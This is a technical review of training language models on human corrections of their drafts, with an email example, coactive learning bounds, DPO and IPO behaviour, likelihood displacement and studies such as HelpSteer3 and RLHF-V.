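The input has to show what the assistant had when it wrote the draft. Suppose that at 9:15, with the draft open, Tom gets a message that Priya is away on Friday. He changes "Friday" to "Monday" and sends the email. In the log, this looks just like the correction of an error, although the assistant did what Tom had asked and he then changed his mind. Training on this pair would penalize the assistant for following a clear instruction. If the program saved Tom's inbox when he pressed "send", the record would be even more misleading, because the assistant would appear to have ignored a message that had not arrived when it wrote the draft.

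Software can catch some of these cases by checking whether the deleted words came from the user's own instruction, as "Friday" did. For others, it would have to ask Tom, perhaps with a button labelled "the plan changed". Tom can also use the field for reasons to explain edits that have nothing to do with the quality of the draft. For instance, he may cut a friendly remark about Priya's holiday because he has decided to copy in her manager. A related problem is that people add facts the model never had, and the doctors' notes that Jeong and colleagues studied suggest that they do this often.

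The outcome field should record whether Tom edited the draft, sent it unchanged or abandoned it. If he closes a draft and writes the email himself, the log should keep the draft and link it to the email he sent. Otherwise the worst drafts disappear from the data, and the assistant seems better than it is.

Empty edits also need care because their frequency varies widely. In two public collections of corrected translations used by Berger and colleagues, editors had left 56.7% of the English–Russian drafts unchanged, but only 6.4% of the English–German ones. The collections contained different kinds of text from different translation systems, so draft quality may explain much of the gap. Draft quality can't explain the gap that Kreutzer and colleagues found, because the same students judged similar drafts from the same system. The students left 26.2% of the sentences unchanged when asked to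 mark errors, but only 0.29% (three of more than a thousand) when asked to correct them. People asked to make corrections tend to find something to correct, so a log should also record the instructions they received.

Recorded times include interruptions, so Kreutzer and colleagues gave their students a pause button, and the study of marked passages discarded extreme times. Reporting both the median and the mean, as *onPanda* does, also helps, because a few very difficult items can raise the mean without affecting the median. The mean is still the right figure for a budget, which has to cover the difficult items too.

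### Two large collections

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 language models, describes a pipeline that added editing to ranking. Annotators held conversations with the models and, at each turn, chose between responses from two different models. They rated how much better the chosen response was on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could then improve it by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Because the model made some of these revisions from an annotator's criticism, not every "edited" response contains a human's wording.

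Only part of the data has this third response. According to the report, 82% of the comparisons in the whole preference collection concerned general English, 7% coding, 5% other languages, and 6% reasoning and tools. Conversations averaged 3.8 turns and responses averaged 284 tokens.

Meta collected the data over six rounds. Between rounds it reviewed the data, gave the annotators feedback and made the prompts harder as the models improved. For training, it kept only the pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". For DPO it relied mainly on the latest batches, because older ones came from models that wrote differently. Selecting data by model requires every record to include the model version.

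A year later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, assigned criticism and editing to different people. Their team at Nvidia wanted to train one model to comment on responses and another to revise them using those comments. The project involved more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and produced comments on 81,642 responses and edited versions of 14,461. The prompts came mostly from people's conversations with ChatGPT and covered general questions, science, coding and 13 languages other than English. Annotators for science and coding needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. All annotators could look up facts online but could not use a language model for help.

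The commenters wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each response, starting with a fixed phrase that rated it as "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. They read two responses to the same prompt before finishing their comments, so that they would not be too harsh about minor faults. Three to five people commented on each response, and the researchers kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most, because early checks had suggested that a person who disagreed with everyone else was usually wrong.

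The editors then revised the responses according to the comments. They did not receive responses that most commenters had rated as perfectly helpful, which needed no editing, or as not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. This saves effort, but a model that learns from these edits is trained on few excellent or very poor drafts.

Each editor also wrote a summary of the changes. A language model checked whether the summary addressed each comment, and the researchers dropped the comments that the summary did not address. This check is indirect, because an editor can claim a change without making it.

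At first, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. For example, one commenter said that a numbered list about destination weddings didn't need its point about "unique experiences". A good edit removed only that point, while a bad one also removed a point about the local economy and added remarks about vendors' prices and marriage law. Wang and colleagues looked at such disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that editors were less willing to acknowledge serious faults in a response because, unlike commenters, they had to spend time fixing them.

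The lengths of the edited texts fit this explanation. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, and deleting is easier than writing. The editors and commenters may also have differed in other ways. For general questions, annotators in Mexico accounted for 44% on the editing side but only 3% on the commenting side, so some disagreements may have been about taste or usage. An edit also counted as bad if it departed from the comments, which does not necessarily make a response worse.

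The researchers had the tasks redone and kept both versions, which gave them 3,274 responses that each had a good and a bad edit. They later used these pairs in training the editing model. Without the comments, the two kinds of edit would have been harder to tell apart, because both look like ordinary corrections in a log.

### Errors that survive editing

People who edit a draft tend to stay close to it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that their students' corrections kept much of the machine translation's structure and word choice, including some of its mistakes. They call this a "telephone game" effect, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and repeat earlier errors. One speaker had mentioned a program called "cadnano", which the machine translated as "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the wrong name. Another had said that she looks at "the chemistry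 of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine translation attached "today" to "looks", and the corrected sentence says that she studies the ocean every day.

Editors miss mistakes like these because the sentence still reads well, especially when it also has a more obvious problem. The study's conditions probably made such mistakes more common, since the students worked without dictionaries and could not watch the talks or read the full transcripts. An editor with better access to the source would presumably catch more of them, but a fluent sentence would still give the editor no reason to check.

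One way to estimate how often editors miss mistakes in a draft is to have some people write the text without seeing the draft, then compare their versions with the edited ones. This costs more than editing, so it makes sense only for a sample. For names, dates and figures, it may be enough to ask editors to check them against the source before editing for style.

### People who correct too much or too little

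Some editors instead change things that were fine. In the translation study, the machine translated "It was a thick forest" using a German word for "thick" that doesn't suit forests. The student corrected that word but also replaced "Es war" ("It was") with a wordier phrase that means the same. Across the study, the students changed more than twice as many words when correcting translations as they marked when only marking errors. Part of that gap arises because marks cannot show every kind of error, but Kreutzer and colleagues also attribute it to over-editing.

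Berger and colleagues claim that corrections are reliable preferences "by construction". They argue that someone who ranks two existing translations may find both plausible and choose almost at random, while an editor writes the second text to improve on the first. This is a good argument for edits that fix something. But when an editor swaps one adequate phrase for another, the logged preference may reflect only habit.

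How much a person changes when correcting text seems to depend partly on that person's habits, which can be quite stable. When Kreutzer and colleagues showed students the same sentences again, each student's corrections agreed with their own earlier ones at an alpha of 0.82, compared with 0.54 between different students. This stability gives developers some hope of adjusting for those habits.

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, in *MIND MELD*, use this kind of consistency to adjust the corrections of people who teach a simulated car to drive. A person watches the car and turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing. Some people turn the wheel too far, others not far enough, and many react late. The method first measures these tendencies on calibration tasks, which are recorded drives with known right answers. A path-planning program finds a route without collisions, and a controller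 calculates the correct wheel angle for each moment. A neural network then learns to predict how far a person's angle is from the correct one:

$$\hat{o}_t = a_t + f(z_t, w_p)$$

Here $a_t$ is the angle that person $p$ chose at time $t$, and $\hat{o}_t$ is the estimate of the correct angle. The term $z_t$ summarizes the angles that the person chose shortly before and after that moment, so the network can allow for late reactions. The vector $w_p$ is a short list of numbers that describes the person's habits. If someone regularly turns the wheel 90 degrees when 60 is correct, $f$ should be about −30 for that person.

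The researchers trained the network on data from 76 people who completed the calibration tasks. For a new person, they froze the network and adjusted only $w_p$, starting from the average of the first group. With 42 new people, this improved the calibration labels by 37.6%. The learned numbers also correlated with people's tendencies to over- or under-correct ($r = -0.47$) and to respond early or late ($r = 0.49$).

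Each of the 42 participants then taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. They did this in random order, once with MIND MELD, once by demonstrating the drive themselves, and once with DAgger, an established method that assumes people's corrections are accurate. With MIND MELD, cars reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with demonstrations. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted later. Participants also rated their workload as lower with MIND MELD than with DAgger, although their task was the same, perhaps because teaching a car that improves is less tiring.

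Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's habits stay the same from one task to the next, but acknowledge that they may change over a longer period. Their participants were mostly students, and the test drive was similar to the calibration drives. The method also requires known right answers for the calibration tasks, which a path planner can compute for driving but not for an email to Priya. A team that employs editors could approximate the method by planting errors in otherwise sound drafts, then counting how many of them each editor fixes and how many sound phrases each editor changes. These counts would measure both tendencies, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the fluent mistakes that a model makes by itself.

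## Turning corrections into preference pairs

A developer who trains an assistant to imitate Tom's edited email assumes that the email is good. A preference pair assumes only that Tom's version is better than the draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims built a theory on this weaker assumption and called it coactive learning. In their theory, the user returns something better than the system's proposal, though not necessarily the best possible result. They proved a limit on how much the user can lose to poor proposals while the system learns.

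### Learning from answers that are only better

In round $t$, the system receives an input $x_t$ and makes a proposal $y_t$, and the user returns $y'_t$. Each result has a utility $U$ for the user, which the system never observes. If $y^*_t$ is the best possible result for that input, the regret is the utility the user loses by getting $y_t$ instead. The aim is a low average regret over $T$ rounds:

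$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big)$$

How fast it falls depends on how much the user improves each proposal. Feedback is strictly $\alpha$-informative if every correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposal and the best result:

$$U(x_t, y'_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big)$$

If a draft is worth 0.4 to Tom, his edited version 0.6 and the best possible email 0.8, his edit closes half the gap. No one closes that much of the gap every time, so the full definition subtracts a slack $\xi_t$ from the right-hand side, where $\xi_t$ is the amount by which the edit in round $t$ falls short of the target. An edit that makes the email worse has a large slack.

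The simplest learner that Shivaswamy and Joachims analyse is the preference perceptron. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, $U(x, y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w_*$ holds the user's unknown weights. For an email, the features might be its formality and its length. The learner starts with all its own weights at zero and always proposes the result that scores highest under them. After each correction, it updates them:

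$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, y'_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

Suppose the draft has a formality of 0.8 and a length of 0.6, and Tom's version has 0.2 and 0.4. The first update then gives weights of −0.6 and −0.2, so the assistant will favour drafts that are less formal and, to a lesser degree, shorter. If Tom leaves a draft unchanged, the weights stay the same because both versions have the same feature values.

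### The regret bound

The proof rests on two facts about the learner's weights. They grow slowly, and every real improvement turns them further towards the user's weights.

1. In each round, the squared length of $w_t$ changes by $2\,w_t \cdot (\phi(x_t, y'_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t))$ plus the squared length of the update. The first part is never positive, because the learner proposed the result it scored highest. The second part is at most $4R^2$, where $R$ is the greatest possible length of a feature vector. After $T$ rounds, the weights therefore have a length of at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.
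2. Multiplying the update by $w_*$ gives exactly $U(x_t, y'_t) - U(x_t, y_t)$, the utility the user gained by correcting. So $w_{T+1} \cdot w_*$ equals the sum of all these gains.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The gains therefore add up to at most $2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$.
4. By the definition of $\alpha$-informative feedback, each gain is at least $\alpha$ times the regret in that round, minus the slack. Substituting this and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound:

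$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

The learner does not need to know $\alpha$, which appears only in the analysis.

With $R = 1$, $\|w_*\| = 1$ and no slack, the bound is $2/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. Utilities then lie between −1 and 1, so the regret in any round is at most 2. The bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 1,600 rounds if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only after 40,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, so edits five times weaker can require 25 times as many rounds. Retraining only once every $k$ rounds multiplies the second term by $\sqrt{k}$, so the same guarantee takes $k$ times as many rounds.

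These figures are worst cases. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users who reordered search results, regret was higher with $\alpha = 0.1$ than with $\alpha = 1$, but by much less than the factor of ten in the bound. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the simulated users only had to close a tenth of the gap, and they often closed more.

More rounds alone do not reduce the slack term. If the slack averages 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.1. The term also includes faults that nobody corrects. When Tom sends a faulty draft unchanged, his gain is zero, so the slack is $\alpha$ times the regret. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the full regret again, so the theorem guarantees nothing about faults that Tom keeps missing.

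No learner can improve on the rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with $T$ inputs that have two possible answers each and share no features, so correcting one gives the learner no information about the next. The right answer is always the one the learner didn't give. With $\|w_*\|$ fixed at 1, each weight has size $1/\sqrt{T}$, and each mistake adds $2/\sqrt{T}$ to the total regret. Even though the user returns the best answer every time, so that $\alpha$ is 1, the average regret still equals the upper bound. Tom's emails are a much easier case, since "Hi Priya" in one email is evidence about the greeting in the next.

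Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, bound the user's work instead of the regret. They assume that a user makes a change only if it raises utility by at least $\kappa$, and they multiply each perceptron update by the number of changes the user made. If the user's utility fits the linear model without noise, the sum of the squared numbers of changes is at most $4R^2\|w_*\|^2/\kappa^2$, however long the system runs. With $R = \|w_*\| = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the user corrects at most 400 proposals. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a mistake in that example loses less than 0.1 in utility once there are more than 400 rounds, so a user with this threshold wouldn't correct it.

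In the simulations, the weighted update saved the most effort in planning a path and a salesperson's route. It did worst in a noiseless task with four salespeople, possibly because it gave too much weight to the first few rounds, when corrections were extensive.

### Do people return something better?

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their basic assumption on records from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions. For each question, the researchers took the first list of results and moved to the top every result the student had clicked, including those from reworded queries. Five assessors had ranked the results by relevance, and the researchers scored each list with a standard measure that gives more credit to relevant results near the top.

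The inferred ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On most of the others the two rankings were identical, because the student had clicked only the first result or none. So among the pairs that differed in quality, the worse ranking was labeled as preferred in about one in seven. About two thirds of the students saw Google's results with the top ten reversed or the first two swapped, and their clicks still gave accurate preferences.

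These students clicked links to find information, not to correct the list. Someone who retypes a sentence has presumably thought about it more than someone who clicks a link, so edits may be more reliable than clicks. But a careless edit can introduce a new mistake, which a click can't.

### From feature weights to language models

A language model doesn't score texts by adding up a fixed list of weighted features, so the perceptron's proof doesn't cover it. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extend the result to any learner that ranks pairs of texts. If the learner ranks a corrected text below its draft, it incurs a loss equal to the difference in utility. With $L_T$ for the total loss over $T$ rounds, the bound becomes:

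$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{L_T}{\alpha T}$$

For the perceptron, $L_T$ is at most $2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$, which gives the earlier bound. Nobody has such a formula for a large neural network, so developers can use the theorem to identify a quantity to keep small, but not to predict how many corrections they will need.

Tucker and colleagues use DPO to teach the model to rank corrected texts above their drafts. This has more in common with the perceptron than it may seem. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, derive the perceptron's update as a gradient step on the loss $1 + w \cdot (\phi(x, y) - \phi(x, y'))$. A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the model's parameters in the direction

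$$\beta\,(1 - p)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's current estimate of the probability that Tom prefers his own version. Both updates add something for the correction and subtract the same thing for the proposal. In the perceptron it is a list of features, and in DPO it is the direction that would make the text more likely.

### Which words the training changes

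Most of an edited text is the same as the draft, and DPO does not treat all the shared words alike. Suppose the assistant writes "Could we reschedule the meeting to Friday?" and Tom changes "reschedule" to "move". If each word is one token, the sentence has three parts:

| Words | Text before them | Effect of a DPO step |
|---|---|---|
| "Could we" | Same in both versions | None, because equal log-probabilities cancel |
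| "move" or "reschedule" | Same in both versions | Pushes "move" up and "reschedule" down |
| "the meeting to Friday" | Differs by one word | Pushes these words up after "move" and down after "reschedule" |

Tom had no complaint about "the meeting to Friday", but those words stay in the loss because the model gives them slightly different probabilities after "move" than after "reschedule". Since the two contexts are so similar, the upward and downward pushes on those probabilities largely cancel. The remaining effect doesn't reflect Tom's preference. More words are affected this way when the change comes near the start of a long email than when it comes in the last line.

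*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a version of the loss that leaves out these later words. It compares only the replacement with the passage it replaced, both following the shared beginning. For Tom's sentence, it compares "move" with "reschedule" after "Could we". The paper presents this as an alternative to imitating the replacement and leaves a systematic comparison of the two to future work.

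### When the better text becomes less likely

DPO rewards a wider gap between the two texts, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. In the earlier DPO example, doubling the probability of Tom's email and halving the draft's gave a 0.8 probability that he prefers his own version. Halving the probability of Tom's email and cutting the draft's to an eighth would give the same figure. The assistant would then be less likely to write what Tom sent, and the lost probability would go to other texts that nobody has checked.

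*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and demonstrates it with a single prompt and one-word answers, so neither long texts nor conflicting examples could be the cause. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but made variants such as lower-case "yes" more likely.

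It happens because a language model scores every possible next word with the same vector, which it computes from the text so far. It multiplies that vector by each word's own vector, so changing the text's vector changes every word's score. Suppose each vector were a single number, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to lower the text's number. Lowering it by one adds 1 to the score of "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never". If the probabilities were 0.6 for "No", 0.3 for "Never" and 0.1 for "Yes", they become 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by more than five to one, as the training pair required, but its most likely answer is "Yes".

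For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive a warning sign that they call the CHES score. If $H'$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred text, and $H$ is the same sum for the other text, the score is

$$H' \cdot H - H' \cdot H' = H' \cdot (H - H')$$

A high score predicts that the preferred text will lose probability. The researchers tested this by dividing a public collection of comparisons into groups by score and training on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred texts lost. In the low-scoring groups, the preferred texts gained probability.

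Similarity in wording was a much worse predictor of the problem. Razin and colleagues write that Pal and colleagues, who proposed a DPO variant called DPO-Positive in 2024, had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it. But when Razin's team grouped pairs by edit distance, the preferred texts gained probability in almost every group. This result may not carry over to corrections, because the pairs came from ordinary comparison data, where even the most similar answers probably differ more than Tom's email differs from its draft.

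The formula suggests which corrections are risky. The words before the first change contribute equally to $H$ and $H'$, so they drop out of the difference. If Tom only deletes words, the draft has extra vectors. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between such vectors were positive, so the extra ones tend to raise the score. If he only adds words, the extra vectors are in the correction and tend to lower the score. In Razin and colleagues' comparisons, the pairs with high scores also often had a longer dispreferred text. By this reasoning, corrections that shorten a text should lead to more displacement than those that lengthen it, though the pairs in this study were not made by editing.

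DPO on pairs of similar responses can weaken the behavior it was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often by training them on pairs of their own responses, with refusals marked as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. An annotator who polishes the wording of an acceptable refusal would produce much the same kind of pair.

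Adding an imitation term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred text, prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores increased refusals further. Filtering this strictly makes sense when a model can generate as many pairs as the developer wants, but a developer with a few thousand human corrections would rather not discard 95% of them.

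### Edited translations

Berger and colleagues tried several of these remedies on real corrections. They trained a language model called Tower-Base on the two collections of corrected translations mentioned earlier. The 7,000 German examples came from Wikipedia, and the 9,290 Russian ones came from Microsoft's work on its Office software. Their experiments compared imitation with preference training, a choice that Misra and colleagues later studied in theory.

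Instead of DPO, they used a related loss called identity preference optimization (IPO):

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the two texts in a pair, however wide it already is, whereas IPO sets a target gap and penalises the model for overshooting it. Berger and colleagues chose IPO because the correction is always preferred to the original, so DPO would push the two texts further apart each time the pair came up. Their $\beta$ of 0.1 sets the target at 5, so the odds between the two texts should shift by a factor of about 150. They point out that a single target may not suit every pair. If two translations share a long beginning, the few words that follow have to account for the whole shift.

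The table gives scores on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality for which higher is better:

| Training | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Imitation of the corrections | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| IPO with an imitation term | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Imitation, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Imitation, then IPO with an imitation term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

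The Russian column shows why preference training alone can fail. Before training, the model often translated the instruction instead of the sentence it was given. IPO trained it to rank the correction above the draft, but both could remain unlikely outputs. When imitation training came first, the model learned to translate, and preference training then improved the result a little.

The final models scored slightly higher than the human corrections, which got 97.01 and 93.78. That doesn't mean that they translated better than the editors, because the scores come from an automatic metric. The researchers also used a smaller version of the same metric to decide when to stop training, which could favour translations that score well on it. A different metric, MetricX, gave a broadly similar ranking.

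The probabilities of the corrections and drafts changed much as the theory suggests. Imitation made both more likely, even though the drafts don't appear in its loss. On the Russian examples, the drafts gained more than the corrections. On the German examples, IPO alone made both less likely and lowered the drafts more. When IPO followed imitation, the German corrections ended up more likely than at the start, while the drafts stayed near or below their starting point.

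Before training, Tower-Base gave the correction a higher average log-probability than the draft in 57.8% of the German test pairs. The best method raised this to only 69.9%. One possible reason the gain wasn't larger is that other translation systems had written the drafts, so Tower-Base was learning to avoid mistakes it might not have made. Tom's assistant, by contrast, would learn from corrections of its own drafts.

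### Giving the changed words more weight

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) dealt with the overlap differently. They wanted to stop a model called Muffin from describing things that aren't in an image. Annotators corrected 1,400 of its responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response. Yu and colleagues replace this sum with a weighted average in which changed words count $\gamma$ times as much as unchanged ones:

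$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{changed}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones, so longer responses gain no advantage. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5. In Tom's seven-word question, "move" would have 45% of the weight instead of 14%. If he had only deleted a word, his version would contain no changed words, so the extra weight would apply only to the draft.

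Human judges found invented details in 74.7% of Muffin's responses before training and in 55.5% afterwards. The 34.8% reduction reported in the paper's abstract covers only invented objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9% of responses. Some of the overall improvement came from training the model on human-labelled questions about images, which Yu and colleagues did in addition to training on corrections. This step alone reduced the overall rate to 65.1%. It did not reduce the rate of invented objects, so that improvement probably came from the corrections.

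The evidence for the weighting itself is thin. The overall rate was 55.5% with weighting and 57.5% with plain DPO on the same corrections, a difference of three responses out of 146. Plain DPO was worse on positions, better on numbers and equal on objects. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) still supports the reasoning behind the method, arguing that scoring whole responses is too coarse for reinforcement learning when invented content is only a small part of an otherwise accurate answer.

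Yu and colleagues also trained another model, LLaVA, on their corrections of Muffin's responses. LLaVA's rate of responses with invented details fell by 5.9% in relative terms, compared with about 26% for Muffin. The two figures are not directly comparable because Muffin's includes the benefit of the extra questions, but they are consistent with the idea that corrections work best on the model that made the mistakes.

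### Corrected pairs and sampled pairs

Yu and colleagues argue that two responses sampled from a model differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as word choice, and that a model needs a lot of data to learn which differences matter. A correction keeps most of the wording and changes only the error. The argument is plausible as long as editors don't also rewrite phrases that were fine.

To test it, they replaced their corrections with 2,200 human rankings from an earlier project called LLaVA-RLHF. Their model invented details about as often when trained on 200 corrections as when trained on the 2,200 rankings. But the earlier project had collected its rankings for a different model and under different instructions, so the type of feedback was not the only difference.

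Tucker and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly, but with simulated users. They first trained an expert model for each task. To simulate a correction, they sampled up to five responses from the expert and returned the least good one that still beat the learner's draft. For the sampled pairs, the learner wrote two responses and the expert's scoring chose the better one without error. Both methods then used DPO. GPT-4 judged the results by comparing each trained model with the original:

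| Task | Wins after training on expert improvements | Wins after training on sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (7 billion parameters) | 67.4% | 56.0% |
| Helpful assistant (13 billion parameters) | 58.8% | 54.4% |

Errors in the simulated corrections made almost no difference to these figures, even though more than 35% of the summary pairs and more than 45% of the assistant pairs were the wrong way round towards the end of training. But these errors were mild compared with those of a person who misreads a draft and inserts a false date. A pair was wrong only when none of the expert's responses beat the draft, and the simulator then returned the best of them.

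The expert also wrote each "correction" in this comparison from scratch instead of editing the draft, so it could differ from the draft as much as any two samples differ. The advantage of these corrections was that they came from a better writer and could show the learner something new. When a learner chooses between two of its own responses, it can only learn from what it can already write. The experiment is good evidence for the advantage of expert responses, but it doesn't test whether a learner learns more from a pair when the two texts are nearly the same.

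In a separate test, Tucker and colleagues simulated edits by letting the expert rewrite only the end of each draft. The learner improved even when the expert rewrote just the last five tokens of a summary. The researchers expect human edits to be more useful, because a real user would more likely change the worst words than the last ones.

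## Choosing between imitation, preference and edit cost

A developer who logs Tom's edits can use them to train a model by imitation, on preference pairs or on edit cost. Misra and colleagues worked out when each of the three should succeed, then ran an experiment on imitation, DPO and two ways of combining them.

### Three uses of one record

Imitation uses only the sent email from Tom's record, while DPO uses both the draft and the sent email. Training on edit cost uses the draft and its edit cost of 0.45, but not the wording of Tom's version.

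The cost reveals that the draft was poor but not why, so the learner has to compare many drafts. If those that open with "Dear" keep costing more than those that open with "Hi", a cost model $f$ can pick up the pattern. Misra and colleagues fit it by least squares:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the observed cost of draft $i$. Reinforcement learning then minimizes the predicted cost, with the usual KL penalty.

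The three methods also treat empty edits differently. If Tom sends a draft unchanged, imitation makes that draft more likely, and the cost model gets an example with a cost of zero. DPO learns nothing from it because the original and edited texts are identical. Berger and colleagues kept the unedited translations in their training data because the imitation term could still use them.

Some systems don't use a cost model. *NES* (2025) describes a program that suggests a developer's next code edit. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning compares each suggestion with the edit the developer actually made. An exact match earns a reward of 1, a suggestion with a similarity above 0.5 earns partial credit, and anything else earns −1. For Tom, this method would score every new draft by its similarity to the email he sent. This is simple, but it assumes he would have sent the same email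 whatever draft he was given, even though people tend to keep much of a draft they edit.

### The balance equation

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues need a human response model. Theirs is a probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$ that a user who sees the draft $y$ will send $y'$. They also define an ideal assistant $\pi_*$, which has the lowest possible edit cost after the KL penalty. It has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with the expected cost $c(x, y)$ as a negative score:

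$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(-c(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

Their main assumption, the balance equation, links the user to this ideal:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose only two emails are possible, a formal one and a friendly one, and the ideal assistant would write the friendly one 80% of the time. The ratio on the right is then 4, so Tom must be four times as likely to change a formal draft into a friendly one as to change a friendly draft into a formal one. For example, he might change 60% of the formal drafts and 15% of the friendly ones.

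This is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the reference model writes the formal email 90% of the time. A pair containing both emails can enter the log in two ways. Either the model writes the formal email and Tom makes it friendly, with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, or the model writes the friendly one and Tom makes it formal, with a probability of $0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.015$. The friendly email is therefore the preferred text in $0.54/0.555$, or 97.3%, of these pairs. In general, with $y$ as the formal email and $y'$ as the friendly one:

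$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x, y) - c(x, y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side comes from using the balance equation to replace the $q$ terms with $\pi_*$, then substituting the definition of $\pi_*$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving a Bradley–Terry model in which a text's score is its negative cost divided by $\beta$. (The paper's main text omits the division by $\beta$, but the appendix includes it.) This justifies using DPO on corrections, even though a person wrote one of the two texts.

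The cancellation works only if the reference model wrote the logged drafts. If an older system wrote them, its probabilities remain in the formula, and the pairs no longer measure only edit cost.

The balance equation also requires people to be somewhat inconsistent. If Tom never turns a friendly email into a formal one, the left side is infinite, but the right side is finite because the ideal assistant always gives the formal email some probability. The appendix gives an example of a user who satisfies the equation, but this user edits oddly, replacing even a perfect draft 45% of the time when there are ten possible texts and a 50% pull towards the best one. Real editors probably satisfy the equation only roughly, as is true of Bradley–Terry for people who choose between texts.

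### What the theorems guarantee

A model trained by imitation learns to write what users send after one round of editing. In the example, Tom sends a friendly email when he fixes a formal draft or leaves a friendly one alone, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.625$. A perfect imitator would write friendly emails 62.5% of the time. That is much better than the reference model's 10%, but more data would not raise it to the ideal 80%.

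Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability, over all drafts, that the user turns a draft into the best possible text. One round of editing then multiplies the distance from the ideal assistant by at most $1 - \gamma$. In the theorem on imitation, the sampling error shrinks as the log grows, but an error proportional to the remaining distance stays.

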